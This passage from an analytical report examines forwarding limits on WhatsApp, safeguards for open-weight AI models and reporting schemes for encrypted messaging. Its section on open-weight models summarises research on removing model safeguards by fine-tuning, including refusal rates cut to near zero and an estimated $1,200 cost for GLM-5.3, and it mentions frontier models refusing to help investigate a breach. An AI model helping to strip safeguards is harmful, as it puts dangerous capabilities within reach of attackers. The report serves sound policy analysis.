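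Suppose one in a thousand readers forwards a message, always to groups of 256 people, which was WhatsApp's maximum when Melo and colleagues wrote. If each sharer can forward it to five chats, *R* is 0.001 × 256 × 5 = 1.28, so the message keeps spreading. If the limit is one chat, *R* falls to 0.256. Each original sharer then leads to about 1.34 sharers, including the original, and the message reaches about 344 people before it stops.

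In this calculation, a limit can also delay a message without containing it. At 256 chats, *R* is about 65.5 and the message gains more than 1,000 new sharers at the second step. At 20 chats this happens at the fifth step, and at five chats at the twenty-eighth.

WhatsApp has since raised the maximum group size to 1,024, which changes the result:

| Groups each sharer sends to | *R* with 256 members | *R* with 1,024 members |
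|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.12 | 20.48 |
| 5 | 1.28 | 5.12 |
| 1 | 0.256 | 1.024 |

In the largest groups, even a limit of one chat leaves *R* slightly above one. Forwarding to five of these groups spreads a message as fast as forwarding to 20 groups of the old maximum size did. The May 2022 rule prevents most of this spread, because users can send a message that has already been forwarded to only one group at a time. If the other four chats are with individuals, *R* is 0.001 × 1,028, or about 1.03, instead of 5.12.

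*R* is lower when groups are smaller than the maximum, as they often are, when their members overlap and when many people never open the message, though repeated forwarding raises it. The most important number is *p*. At the value of 0.1 that Melo and colleagues used for their estimates in minutes, a limit of one chat in groups of 256 still gives an *R* of 25.6. Under that limit, a message dies out only if fewer than one reader in 256 forwards it, or one in 1,024 in the largest groups. An alarming rumour about kidnapped children could easily exceed that rate.

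The one-chat limit also takes effect late, only after a message has passed through a chain of five chats. Under the 2020 rules, a message forwarded by two in every thousand readers would have started with an *R* of 2.56 and reached about 110 new sharers by the fifth step. *R* would then have fallen to 0.512, and the number of new sharers would have begun to shrink.

### What WhatsApp's figures measure

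In its April 2020 announcement, WhatsApp reported that its earlier limits had reduced forwards by 25% worldwide. Four years later, it told the Mozilla Foundation that the one-chat limit had reduced highly forwarded messages by over 70%. It did not explain how it had measured either reduction.

The rule alone should produce a large fall in forwards. Someone who used to forward a message to five chats in one action and now chooses one sends 80% fewer forwards without becoming any more careful about the truth. The figures are still useful because they suggest that most people did not bother to forward the message separately to all five chats, which is the effect friction is meant to have.

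But both figures count messages that WhatsApp can't read. False messages may have made up a larger or smaller share of those that disappeared than of those that remained. WhatsApp told Mozilla that many of its constraints affect harmless messages. Mozilla asked how the company judged whether it had disrupted deliberate disinformation campaigns, and concluded that outsiders could only speculate without more data.

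Highly forwarded messages are also a small part of what people receive. *WhatsApp Explorer* (2024), which presents a tool for donating chats to researchers, found that they made up only around 1% of the content from donors in India and Brazil. The limits had already taken effect, so this figure does not show how common such messages were before.

The 70% figure depends on the counter, which misses a lot of viral content. *Don't Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 10 million messages from 1,101 public groups that discussed politics in Brazil. For media that had the "Forwarded many times" label at least once in the data, 59% of the duplicates lacked it. Some of the unlabelled copies may have been on shorter chains, and others may have come from users who deliberately got around the system, which the study found easy to do. Either way, viral content can keep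 circulating without the label, so a fall in labelled messages may overstate the fall in viral ones.

Facebook's *How WhatsApp Is Fighting Misinformation in Brazil* acknowledges that information "can go viral on WhatsApp even with these limits in place".

### Whether people believe less when they see less

Researchers cannot easily switch off forwarding limits for only some users and compare the two groups, but they can pay volunteers to see less on WhatsApp and then ask them what they remember and believe.

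In *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) report an experiment in which WhatsApp users stopped opening media before Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The researchers focused on images, video and audio because most misinformation on WhatsApp takes those forms. They enrolled 773 adults through Facebook advertisements, according to their slides, *Misinformation Exposure Beyond Traditional Feeds*. The treatment group turned off automatic media downloads and agreed not to open any media for three weeks. The control group did the same for three days. Participants sent in screenshots of their storage settings to show that they had complied.

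After the election, the researchers showed participants false rumours from fact-checking sites and true headlines from the mainstream press. The treatment group recalled fewer of the rumours, by 0.38 standard deviations, a moderate effect for this kind of experiment. It also recalled fewer true stories, but the drop was much smaller. The two groups were equally good at telling true stories from false ones, and the researchers found no difference in political polarisation or well-being.

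The average combines two opposite effects. People who had been receiving political content on WhatsApp several times a day became better at identifying false rumours, while people who had rarely received any became worse. One possible reason is that the second group lost some real news but had been seeing few rumours to begin with.

The same team and others repeated the experiment on a larger scale during the 2024 elections in India, South Africa and Brazil. In *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections*, Majumdar, Ventura and colleagues (2025) report enrolling 2,426 people and keeping 2,220 in the final sample. For four weeks, one group avoided media on WhatsApp and another limited its time on the app to ten minutes a day, according to the abstract, or five, according to the researchers' slides. Participants then judged eight headlines, half of them false.

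Both treatments reduced exposure to misinformation and uncivil political discussion, and participants again saw less real news. They became no better at judging the headlines, and their political attitudes did not change. This time they reported feeling happier, particularly if they spent the time they saved on offline activities.

These treatments were much harsher than a forwarding limit. If people who give up nearly all images and video for three or four weeks believe the same things as before, a 25% fall in forwards is unlikely to change many minds during a campaign. The experiments also have weaknesses. They relied on paid volunteers and on what people remembered seeing. They changed only what the volunteers saw while most people around them used WhatsApp as usual, whereas a forwarding limit affects whole networks for years.

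What recipients believe on average matters more for some harms than for others. A rumour can get someone killed if a few dozen people in one village act on it the same evening, even if most recipients ignore it. A delay of a few hours might plausibly help by giving the police time to arrive, but neither the experiments nor WhatsApp's figures test this.

### Privacy, evasion and the official app

Forwarding limits reduce privacy very little. WhatsApp learns nothing new about what a message contains, so the scheme meets Scheffler and Mayer's standard of full client privacy. Recipients can tell from the label that the sender did not write the message, and roughly how far it has travelled, but the label identifies nobody. The main drawback for users is inconvenience, because the app limits the forwarding of a vaccination timetable in the same way as a hoax.

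Users can evade the limits with little skill. The simplest way is to forward a message to one chat after another. Users can also send the content as a new message, which has no forwarding history, so the counter starts from zero. Unofficial versions of the app can ignore the limits entirely, although WhatsApp can ban accounts whose metadata suggests bulk or automated messaging.

Organised campaigns can also reach a large audience without long forwarding chains. An investigation described by Tech Policy Press found that the Bharatiya Janata Party, India's governing party, operated at least 5 million WhatsApp groups and could send information across the country "within 12 minutes". An organisation that runs both the sending and receiving groups doesn't need ordinary users to forward its messages. This is why the Mozilla Foundation also asked WhatsApp to reduce broadcast lists to 50 people and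 to disable Communities during elections.

The limits are designed for campaigns that rely on many copies of one message. Generative AI makes the counter easier to avoid for another reason, which is that a propagandist with a local model can produce hundreds of differently worded versions at almost no cost, and each starts its own chain. The limits should therefore be more useful against a single striking deepfake, which people forward because they want others to see that particular video, than against large amounts of generated text.

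The limits still had a large effect on forwarding because most people never tried to get around them. WhatsApp needed millions of casual users to forward a little less, even if the most determined users did not, and nearly all of those casual users had the official app and accepted its updates. A forwarding limit can reduce harm only if the harm depends on wide circulation and most of the people who would circulate the content use software that the operator controls. A viral deepfake on WhatsApp meets both conditions, but a scam message to one victim does not meet the first, and neither do weapons instructions that never leave a laptop.

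## Making local models harder to obtain, alter and misuse

Unlike WhatsApp, the developer of an open-weight model has to add most obstacles to misuse before release. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, make the safeguards harder to remove or delay the release. After release, distribution sites can refuse to host a model, and the makers of local software can add filters and warnings.

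None of these measures lets anyone read a user's prompts, so they have little effect on privacy. Evasion is a bigger problem, because a safeguard in an open-weight model has to keep working even when people modify the model.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model cannot easily provide information it never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance*, using biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Some models were trained on all of the data and others on a version filtered to remove that biology.

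The filter worked in two stages. A program first searched each document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and kept any document with fewer than two of them. This cleared more than 90% of the documents with very little computation. A classifier then selected which of the rest to remove. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist caught, about 8% of the main training data.

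The researchers tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46% on the original set, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models scored much lower than the unfiltered one, and did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. Filtering did not reduce their general knowledge.

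The researchers then tried to teach the missing biology back to the models by training them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. This took 10,000 steps, each of which updates the weights once. The filtered models still resisted relearning the material, whereas safeguards that developers add after the main training had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

The attack's ten thousand steps took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost roughly $100 at a rental price of $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be harder to obtain than the computing power. The biology documents and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and someone assembling truly dangerous material would also need expert help. But the researchers did not measure how good the material would have to be.

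Filtering also fails when a user supplies the missing information. In another test, the researchers gave the models 1,000 questions together with scientific abstracts that contained the answers, and the filtered models did well. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of a harmful topic, largely prevented the models from using the abstracts to answer. No combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the text.

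O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could search for the same passages directly, so the model would add little. But Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than novices do, and the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model would be a worse research assistant even with a search tool, though Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

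Filtering seems to work much better against some misuses than others. When other researchers removed toxic text from the training data, their models were not consistently harder to retrain and were sometimes easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to help with anything, from almost any text. If they are right, filtering will do little against fraud and propaganda, which mostly require fluent writing. Hacking is also difficult to address this way, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

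OpenAI had less success with a milder approach. It filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount it used from several other biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. This does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving a subject is very different from removing nearly all of it. But it means readers can't tell much about how well a filter works from a developer's statement that it "filtered" its data.

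### Safeguards that resist retraining

After a model's main training, most developers teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make this harder to undo, for example by simulating attacks during training.

The inventors of such methods often report that their models withstand training on thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues report that even the best methods last only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them. Methods that survive longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

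Unlearning, a related approach, is meant to delete knowledge the model already has. Tse and colleagues conclude that current methods tend to hide the knowledge instead, and that researchers have broken some of them by retraining a model on as few as ten examples. They also cite evidence that larger models gain more dangerous capability than smaller ones when someone removes their safeguards.

### Attacking a model before its release

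Testing a model only as its developer releases it is misleading if someone can easily change it. OpenAI therefore attacked its own model, gpt-oss-120b, before publishing the weights in August 2025 (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The company assumed an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

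The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero, but it remained just as capable on general tests. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology, using specialist data and a web browser, and trained another in hacking, using 264 puzzles from security competitions.

In biology, the extra training helped considerably. On OpenAI's own four tests, the altered model still scored below o3, then one of the company's leading closed models, on three and one point above it on the fourth. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

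The extra training in hacking made almost no difference. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The altered model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or stopped too early, and more hacking practice did not fix these problems.

OpenAI released the weights after its internal safety group concluded that the altered model had not reached "High" capability in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, a model reaches that level if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

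OpenAI was judging its own product, but the test was much more demanding than checking how often a model refuses. Wallace and colleagues did not give rival open-weight models the same extra training as gpt-oss, a flaw that probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous. The comparison with rivals can also miss a gradual increase in danger. If every developer releases a model that is only slightly more dangerous than the last, no single release looks significant, but together they can take open-weight models past a dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged this and warned that even small open models might reach "High" capability if progress continued.

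Few other developers seem to have run such tests. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families released in 2025, one from each of ten organisations:

| Measure | Families whose documentation mentions it |
|---|---|
| Selecting or filtering training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Tests of what happens when someone tampers with the model | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
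| Tamper-resistant training | None |
| Staged release | None |
| Ways to trace copies of the model | None |

A developer may do more than it documents, and Casper and colleagues did not judge how well any measure worked. Some of the six mentions of data selection concerned later safety training, which is easier to undo than filtering the main training data. Developers documented even less for image and video models that people often use to make deepfakes. Only the developers of FLUX and Wan2.x reported selecting data for safety, and none of these models' developers reported any of the other measures.

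### Delaying the release: GLM-5.3

The documentation for GLM-4.5, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, mentioned none of the five measures. In August 2026, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of a much more capable model, GLM-5.3, because of its hacking ability. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters he knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before (reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*).

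Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. It published the weights on 28 August, according to *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026).

Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai, present this as a good example of staged release. They say vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, and the company widened access later. But ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) reports that paying subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could already use GLM-5.3 when the company announced it. The two accounts could both be true if, as eWeek reports, Z.ai reserved only the most sensitive hacking features for its partners.

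A hosted stage temporarily gives a developer some of the advantages of a closed model. The developer can see how people try to misuse the model and correct the safeguards before losing control of it. In this case the hosted stage also gave defenders some time to repair software, though two weeks is short for the more than 2,400 security flaws that Z.ai said its models had found in widely used programs. Z.ai also invited maintainers of open-source projects to have their code scanned.

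The safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 did not hold for long after its release. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in an analysis published on 29 September, estimated that removing them cost about $1,200. In one of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its hacking ability, succeeded in 56. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had an interest in this result. But Z.ai itself had admitted that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public, according to *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026).

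GLM-5.3's size also makes it hard to run. Cornelißen puts the minimum at 217 GB of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has. This will stop most individuals from running it at home, but not a company or criminal group that can rent servers.

Developers could also keep part of a model on their own servers while users run the rest. Every request would then pass through the developer, which could refuse it. Casper and colleagues regard this as a possible intermediate stage, but it slows the model down, and attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small. Users also could not run such a model offline, which removes one of the main reasons for using a local model.

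### Gates, licences and removals by hosts

A developer can ask people to identify themselves or apply for access before they download a model. This controls access only to the official copy, since anyone who downloads the files can pass them on. It is most useful when the developer approves a small number of researchers, who have reputations to lose and can be held to a contract.

Licences can prohibit certain uses of a model, but users can ignore them. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), Meta's licence for its open-weight models prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used the models anyway. People who upload altered versions of a model also do not reliably keep the original licence terms, so the restrictions can be lost.

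Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model to others as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The people most likely to misuse the model are harder to find and to sue than these very large cloud companies.

Distribution sites have more practical power, because they can delete a model that thousands of people would otherwise find through a simple search. But Casper and colleagues note that sites such as Hugging Face can struggle to identify models that break their rules, and that testing every upload would be expensive. A model's name and description may also give no sign of its purpose.

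Payment companies can pressure hosts that are reluctant to act. Researchers had found tens of thousands of models tagged as celebrities on Civitai, which banned models of real people in May 2025 after pressure from payment processors. The news site 404 Media later reported that users had moved many of these models to Hugging Face. The removals still made the models harder to find, and casual users may not have followed them. A payment company's decision can also affect lawful material, and people who lose access to it have no obvious way to appeal.

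### Laws against the tools

Removing a model from a website does not make it illegal to own, so some governments have moved to outlaw tools built for abuse. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, contained an offence covering AI models designed to make sexual images of children. EU lawmakers considered amending the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, to ban "nudifier" apps, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes.

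Laws of this kind fit local generation fairly well because they don't require anyone to monitor private devices. They apply to the people who make and distribute specialised models, whose activity is easier to see than users' prompts. If possession is also an offence, the police can act when they find the model on a seized computer, even if its owner has deleted the images.

The tool is hard to define in law. A model trained on abuse images has an obvious purpose, and so does an app that advertises fake nudes. But a general-purpose image model can make the same images with little or no alteration, and a law broad enough to cover it would also cover millions of people who use it for harmless purposes, such as drawing landscapes. It is also easier to enforce a law against an app with customers and a bank account than against an anonymous uploader abroad.

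More general rules apply to the most capable models. Under the EU's code of practice for the AI Act, providers of models that pose systemic risk, including open models, must evaluate and attack their models before release and report serious incidents. Someone who modifies a model can become its legal provider if the change significantly alters its capabilities or risks. In principle, this could include a person who removes a powerful model's safeguards. Tse and colleagues say it is still unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model to do harm.

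### Filters and warnings on the device

Several developers, including Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA, publish separate filter models that check prompts and answers. A company that builds a chatbot on an open-weight model can use such a filter to protect its customers, but a person running the model at home can leave it out.

Tse and colleagues still see some value in filters for private users, because filters prevent accidental misuse and deter people with little skill or determination. Makers of local software could increase that value by switching a filter on by default, since many people never change their settings. But a default affects only people who choose that software.

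A warning is milder because it leaves the choice to the user. The best evidence on warnings comes from research on sexual images. The criminologist Jeremy Prichard and colleagues set up a decoy website that appeared to offer "barely legal" pornography. They randomly assigned the men who clicked on it either to see a warning first or to go straight to the entry page. Fewer of the men who saw a warning tried to enter. In a second experiment, the decoy site offered men free pornography if they uploaded sexual images of women, and warnings again deterred some of them.

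These men did not know they were in an experiment, so they had no reason to behave well for the researchers. However, the experiments measured only one decision on one website, and a man who turned back may have looked for the same thing elsewhere.

Pornhub tried a warning on a much larger scale in Britain. When someone searched for terms linked to child abuse, the site showed a message saying that such material was illegal, and a chatbot called reThink offered to connect them to a confidential helpline. An evaluation found that these searches fell during the trial. This is weaker evidence of cause than the experiments provide, because the trial did not randomly assign which users saw the chatbot.

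Warnings should transfer best to places where an operator still controls what people see. A site like Hugging Face or Civitai could show one when somebody searches for a model that undresses people, and offer help in the same message. It would reach users while some are still undecided and before the site loses contact with them. Warnings inside a local program would reach users later and be easier to remove. They would also have less force, because an offline user knows that nobody is watching. A warning is unlikely to affect someone who has already decided to make money from fraud.

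### What it costs to remove a safeguard

Getting around a safeguard takes more than money. Zhang describes attackers by six attributes, including technical skill, knowledge of the relevant field, funds and how long they are willing to work. A safeguard that costs $100 to remove may still stop somebody who has the money but doesn't know where to begin.

| Barrier | Effort to get past it | Whom it stops if they work alone |
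|---|---|---|
| Filter supplied with the model | Almost none | People who misuse a model by accident or on impulse |
| Training to refuse | Often a few hundred training steps or fewer; about $1,200 for GLM-5.3 | Most ordinary users |
| Filtered training data on a narrow science | More than 17 hours on two data-centre chips for a small model, plus specialist text | Skilled developers who cannot obtain the text |
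| Keeping the weights closed | Training a comparable model from scratch, or stealing the weights | Nearly everyone |

The last column is optimistic because people can share altered copies, which spreads the cost over many users. The uncensored models that Lin and colleagues counted had an average of 15,461 downloads each. If removing a model's safeguards cost $1,200 and the altered copy was downloaded as often, the cost would be about eight cents per download. A safeguard ten times as expensive to remove would raise this to about 78 cents. Spending more on the same kind of safeguard does little to stop ordinary users from getting an altered copy once one is available, but it delays the first copy and reduces the number of people able to make one.

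Whether someone publishes the first copy of a model with its safeguards removed probably depends on the misuse. Hobbyists publish uncensored chatbots and gain a following by doing so. A group that had spent months restoring a model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens would have good reasons to keep it secret. Safeguards that take a lot of work to remove may therefore remain useful against the rarest and worst misuses, even though they fail against common ones. *Deep Ignorance* is also encouraging because filtering training data works best on narrow scientific knowledge, and misuse of that knowledge on a private laptop leaves the fewest other chances to intervene.

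### What gating costs everyone else

The main argument for open weights is that most people who benefit from them could not get the same benefits from a hosted model. Some safety research requires direct access to a model's parameters. Speakers of less common languages can adapt a model to their language when its developer has no commercial reason to do so. Outsiders can check a company's claims about its model, and no provider can withdraw the model or raise its price.

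Özcan and colleagues, who want developers to release the most capable models openly only after showing that doing so is safe, also recognise these benefits. They found little direct evidence of how large the economic benefits are. They cite nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on GitHub in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before. This figure shows that many people build with open tools, but it doesn't measure how much they would lose if a few of the most capable models stayed closed.

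OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are most capable of attacking software, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. This is a reasonable precaution, but security researchers complain that it favours established companies over volunteers who maintain widely used programs. Registration also reveals who is interested in such a model, but not what they would do with a local copy.

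Refusals can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face investigated a security breach in 2026, American frontier models declined to help, Axios reported. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai. A model that doesn't refuse such requests would be just as useful to an attacker. A developer that publishes weights has to judge in advance whether it will help more defenders or more attackers, and it will see very little evidence afterwards about whether it was right.

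## User reports and tiplines in encrypted messaging

End-to-end encryption hides a message from the company that operates the service, but the recipient can read the message and show it to anyone. If Anna sends Ben a threat, he can pass it to the operator, a newspaper or the police without exposing any other message. Kamara and colleagues point out that Anna and Ben keep the encryption keys, and that the operator sees only what one of them chooses to disclose. Meta's *Launching Default End-to-End Encryption on Messenger* (2023) promises that nobody, including Meta, can see what people send unless a user chooses to report it.

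An operator still needs a way to check such a report. Moderators on an ordinary service can look up the message on the company's servers. They can't do that on an encrypted service, so Ben could invent a threat or edit a real message, and Anna could deny sending a message that she did send.

### Message franking

Facebook's solution was message franking. *Messenger Secret Conversations* (Facebook, 2016) compares it to stamping a message without reading it. It uses a standard function called HMAC, which turns a key and a message into a short fingerprint. The same key and message always give the same fingerprint, and nobody has a practical way to find a different message that matches it.

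1. Anna's app generates a fresh random key *k* and computes a fingerprint of her message *m*, *C* = HMAC(*k*, *m*). It encrypts *m* and *k* together for Ben and sends *C* alongside them.
2. Facebook's server cannot read *m*, but it receives *C* and knows who is writing to whom and when. It uses its own secret key *s* to compute a tag, *T* = HMAC(*s*, *C* and these metadata), and passes *C* and *T* on to Ben.
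3. Ben's app decrypts *m* and *k* and computes the fingerprint again. If the result differs from *C*, the app discards the message without showing it.
4. If Ben reports the message, his app sends Facebook *m*, *k*, *T* and the metadata. Facebook recomputes *C* from *m* and *k*, then uses *s* to check that *T* is genuine.

Ben's app checks *C* before showing him the message. Otherwise, Anna could attach a false fingerprint to a threat, and Ben would read it but never be able to prove she sent it. Ben can't pass off an altered message as Anna's, because changing even one word gives it a different fingerprint, for which Facebook never issued a tag. *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (Namavari and Ristenpart, 2025) notes that Facebook's first design had a flaw that let a sender make messages unreportable, and that later designs fixed it.

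A valid report proves that Anna's account sent Ben these exact words at this time, but not that Anna wrote them, that they are false, or that she was holding the phone. Facebook learns nothing about Anna's other messages. If she had forwarded the message, Facebook would not learn where she got it or who else received it.

Franking's main drawback is that it weakens deniability, the property that nobody can prove who sent a given message. Anna can no longer deny to Facebook that she sent the message, but she can still deny it to everyone else, because only Facebook has the key *s* that verifies the tag. A journalist who obtained Ben's report would have to take Facebook's word that it was genuine. Some services consider even this loss of deniability unacceptable. Kamara and colleagues reported in 2021 that neither WhatsApp nor Signal used franking, and that the designers of the encryption protocol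 behind both apps regarded deniability as important for privacy. But franking can also protect the person who reports, because someone who receives an illegal image can prove that they were its recipient and not its source.

A single message can be misleading without the conversation around it, so moderators usually ask for several. Franking lets them verify each message but doesn't reveal whether the reporter left any out. In an example from Namavari and Ristenpart, Bob appears to mock Alice's loss if her report omits the earlier message he was replying to. Timestamps don't show which message he was answering, because he may have sent his reply before he received Alice's last message.

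In a proposed scheme called transcript franking, the server keeps four counters for each two-person conversation, recording how many messages each person has sent and received. The server certifies the current counts every time someone sends or receives a message. A user can then report any selection of messages, including their own, and the moderator can see their order and how many messages are missing. The server has to store slightly more data about each conversation, but it gets no information about the content of unreported messages.

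### Tracing a message to its source

Franking identifies the last person to send a message, who may be forwarding a hoax they believe. *Traceback for End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* (Tyagi, Miers and Ristenpart, 2019) extended franking so that a report could reveal who first sent the message.

Suppose Anna sends a message *m* to Ben, who forwards it to Chloe. Anna's and Ben's apps share a tracing key *k*₁ for the first transfer, and Ben's and Chloe's apps share *k*₂ for the second. For each transfer, the server stores an entry labelled with a fingerprint computed from the message and that transfer's tracing key. The entry for Ben's transfer contains *k*₁, encrypted with *k*₂. The entry for Anna's contains a random key that matches no earlier transfer, because she was the first sender.

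If Chloe reports the message, she gives the server *m* and *k*₂. The server computes the label, finds Ben's entry and decrypts *k*₁. It then uses *k*₁ to find Anna's entry. That entry doesn't lead to an earlier one, so Anna must be the source. Until someone reports the message, the server can't decrypt the entries because only the users have the keys, and the users don't have access to the entries. A second version also stores pointers in the other direction, so the operator can find everyone who received the message and, for example, send them a correction.

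The computing takes less than a tenth of a millisecond for each message in the chain. Storage is a bigger burden, at about two terabytes a month for a service that carries a billion messages a day.

The loss of privacy is much greater than with franking because a report now exposes people who never took part in the reporter's conversation. In an example from Kamara and colleagues, a report from a recipient a thousand links from the source would reveal the previous 999 recipients. *Fighting Fake News in Encrypted Messaging* (Liu, Roche and colleagues, 2021) warns that a government agent who received a leaked document could expose the leaker with a single complaint.

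Peale, Eskandarian and Boneh, in *Secure Complaint-Enabled Source-Tracking for Encrypted Messaging*, reduce the exposure by revealing only the first sender of a reported message. This protects someone who forwarded a hoax, but not a leaker who sent the original message. Their server stores nothing for each message, because the information needed for tracing travels with the message.

Tracing, like WhatsApp's forwarding counter, follows only messages that people share with the app's forward function, so anyone who retypes a message or uploads a file again appears to be its source. Peale and colleagues acknowledge that these systems find the first person to send a message that others forwarded, who may not be its author. Tracing a deepfake made with a local model leads to the account that first brought it into the app, whose owner may have found it elsewhere.

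### Waiting for many complaints

FACTS, a system by Liu and colleagues, reveals a message and its first sender only after many recipients have complained. They argue that misinformation does the most damage when it goes viral, whereas a leak or a private conversation reaches few people and should stay private. The problem is counting complaints without letting the server see which messages they are about.

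The server keeps a long row of bits, all starting at 0. Each new message corresponds to a random selection of these bits, which its recipients can work out but the server cannot. When a recipient complains, their app changes one of the message's bits to 1. Each user can change only a small personal set of bits, so nobody can run up a message's count alone. If none of the message's remaining 0 bits are in the user's set, the app changes another bit from that set, so the server can't distinguish the two cases. Once enough of the message's bits are 1, the next complainant's app reveals the message and its originator to the operator.

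The count is approximate because different messages share bits. Liu and colleagues put the error below 10% in theory and below 3% in most realistic conditions. With a threshold of 1,000 complaints, a 3% error would mean that a message was disclosed after between 970 and 1,030 complaints. The system can handle millions of complaints a day with 12 megabytes of storage, but it works well only for thresholds in the hundreds or higher. *Anonymous Complaint Aggregation* (2024) describes a successor that uses two servers to count exactly and never discloses a message too early.

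FACTS reveals to the operator who complains, but not which message they complain about. If Ben complains moments after Anna writes to him, the operator can reasonably guess that he is complaining about her message.

| Scheme | What triggers disclosure | What the operator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Message franking | One report | The message and the person who sent it to the reporter |
| Traceback | One report | The message and everyone on the path from the source, or everyone who received it |
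| Source-tracking | One report | The message and its first sender |
| FACTS | Usually hundreds of complaints | The message and its first sender, as well as who has complained about anything |

A threshold of hundreds of complaints works for a fake video of a candidate that reaches half a country. It would not help a teenager whose classmates share a fake nude of her in a group of 20, because the group is too small to produce that many complaints.

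### India's traceability rule

In 2021 the Indian government made tracing a legal requirement. Under Rule 4(2) of its new rules for online services, messaging services with more than 5 million registered users in the country must be able to identify the "first originator" of a message in India when a court or the government orders it. In the academic schemes, by contrast, tracing starts when a recipient complains.

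According to Kamara and colleagues, the government suggested two ways to comply. A service could attach the originator's encrypted identity to every message, or it could keep a database of hashes of everything its users send. Police with a copy of an illegal video could then look up its hash and find the first account to send it. Either way, the service would have to make every message traceable, including the vast majority that no court will ask about.

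WhatsApp asked the Delhi High Court to declare the rule unconstitutional and to protect the company from criminal liability for not complying (Oneindia's *Delhi HC asks Centre to respond to pleas by FB, WhatsApp*). At a hearing in April 2024, its lawyer said that WhatsApp would leave India, where it had over 400 million users, if it had to break encryption (Outlook Business' *Will WhatsApp Shut Down In India?*). The judges asked whether other countries had considered the question, and the lawyer replied that no other country had such a rule, "not even in Brazil" (Udayavani's *Delhi HC adjourns hearing on Facebook, WhatsApp pleas challenging IT rules*, 2024). Brazilian lawmakers had proposed one in 2020. The court spoke of balancing privacy against the need to deal with objectionable content and communal violence (Editorji's *WhatsApp's big warning*).

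The case is still undecided. *Can India Force WhatsApp To Break End-to-End Encryption?* (Naregal, 2026) described it in August 2026 as pending since 2021. In early December, *WhatsApp Resists India's SIM-Binding Rules, Gets December 31 Ultimatum* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that WhatsApp was still fighting the tracing rule and resisting a new demand to tie accounts to SIM cards.

*On the Feasibility of Secure Traceability in End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* (2021) examines WhatsApp's argument that "traceability breaks end-to-end encryption". Whether this is true depends on what encryption is supposed to guarantee. Tyagi and colleagues showed that a service can support tracing without being able to read unreported messages. But Kamara and colleagues think users also expect the operator to learn only what the sender or recipient chooses to reveal, and no tracing system can meet that expectation.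 Scheffler and Mayer's definition of full client privacy is similarly strict.

The police might also gain little from tracing. In *Thinking about traceability* (2021), the cryptographer Matthew Green is very sceptical that it would catch any criminal who takes steps to avoid being traced. It would work best against people who did not expect anyone to look for them, many of whom will have shared a rumour in good faith.

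### How a tipline works

A tipline needs no change to the encryption or the app, and fact-checkers can run one without the operator's involvement.

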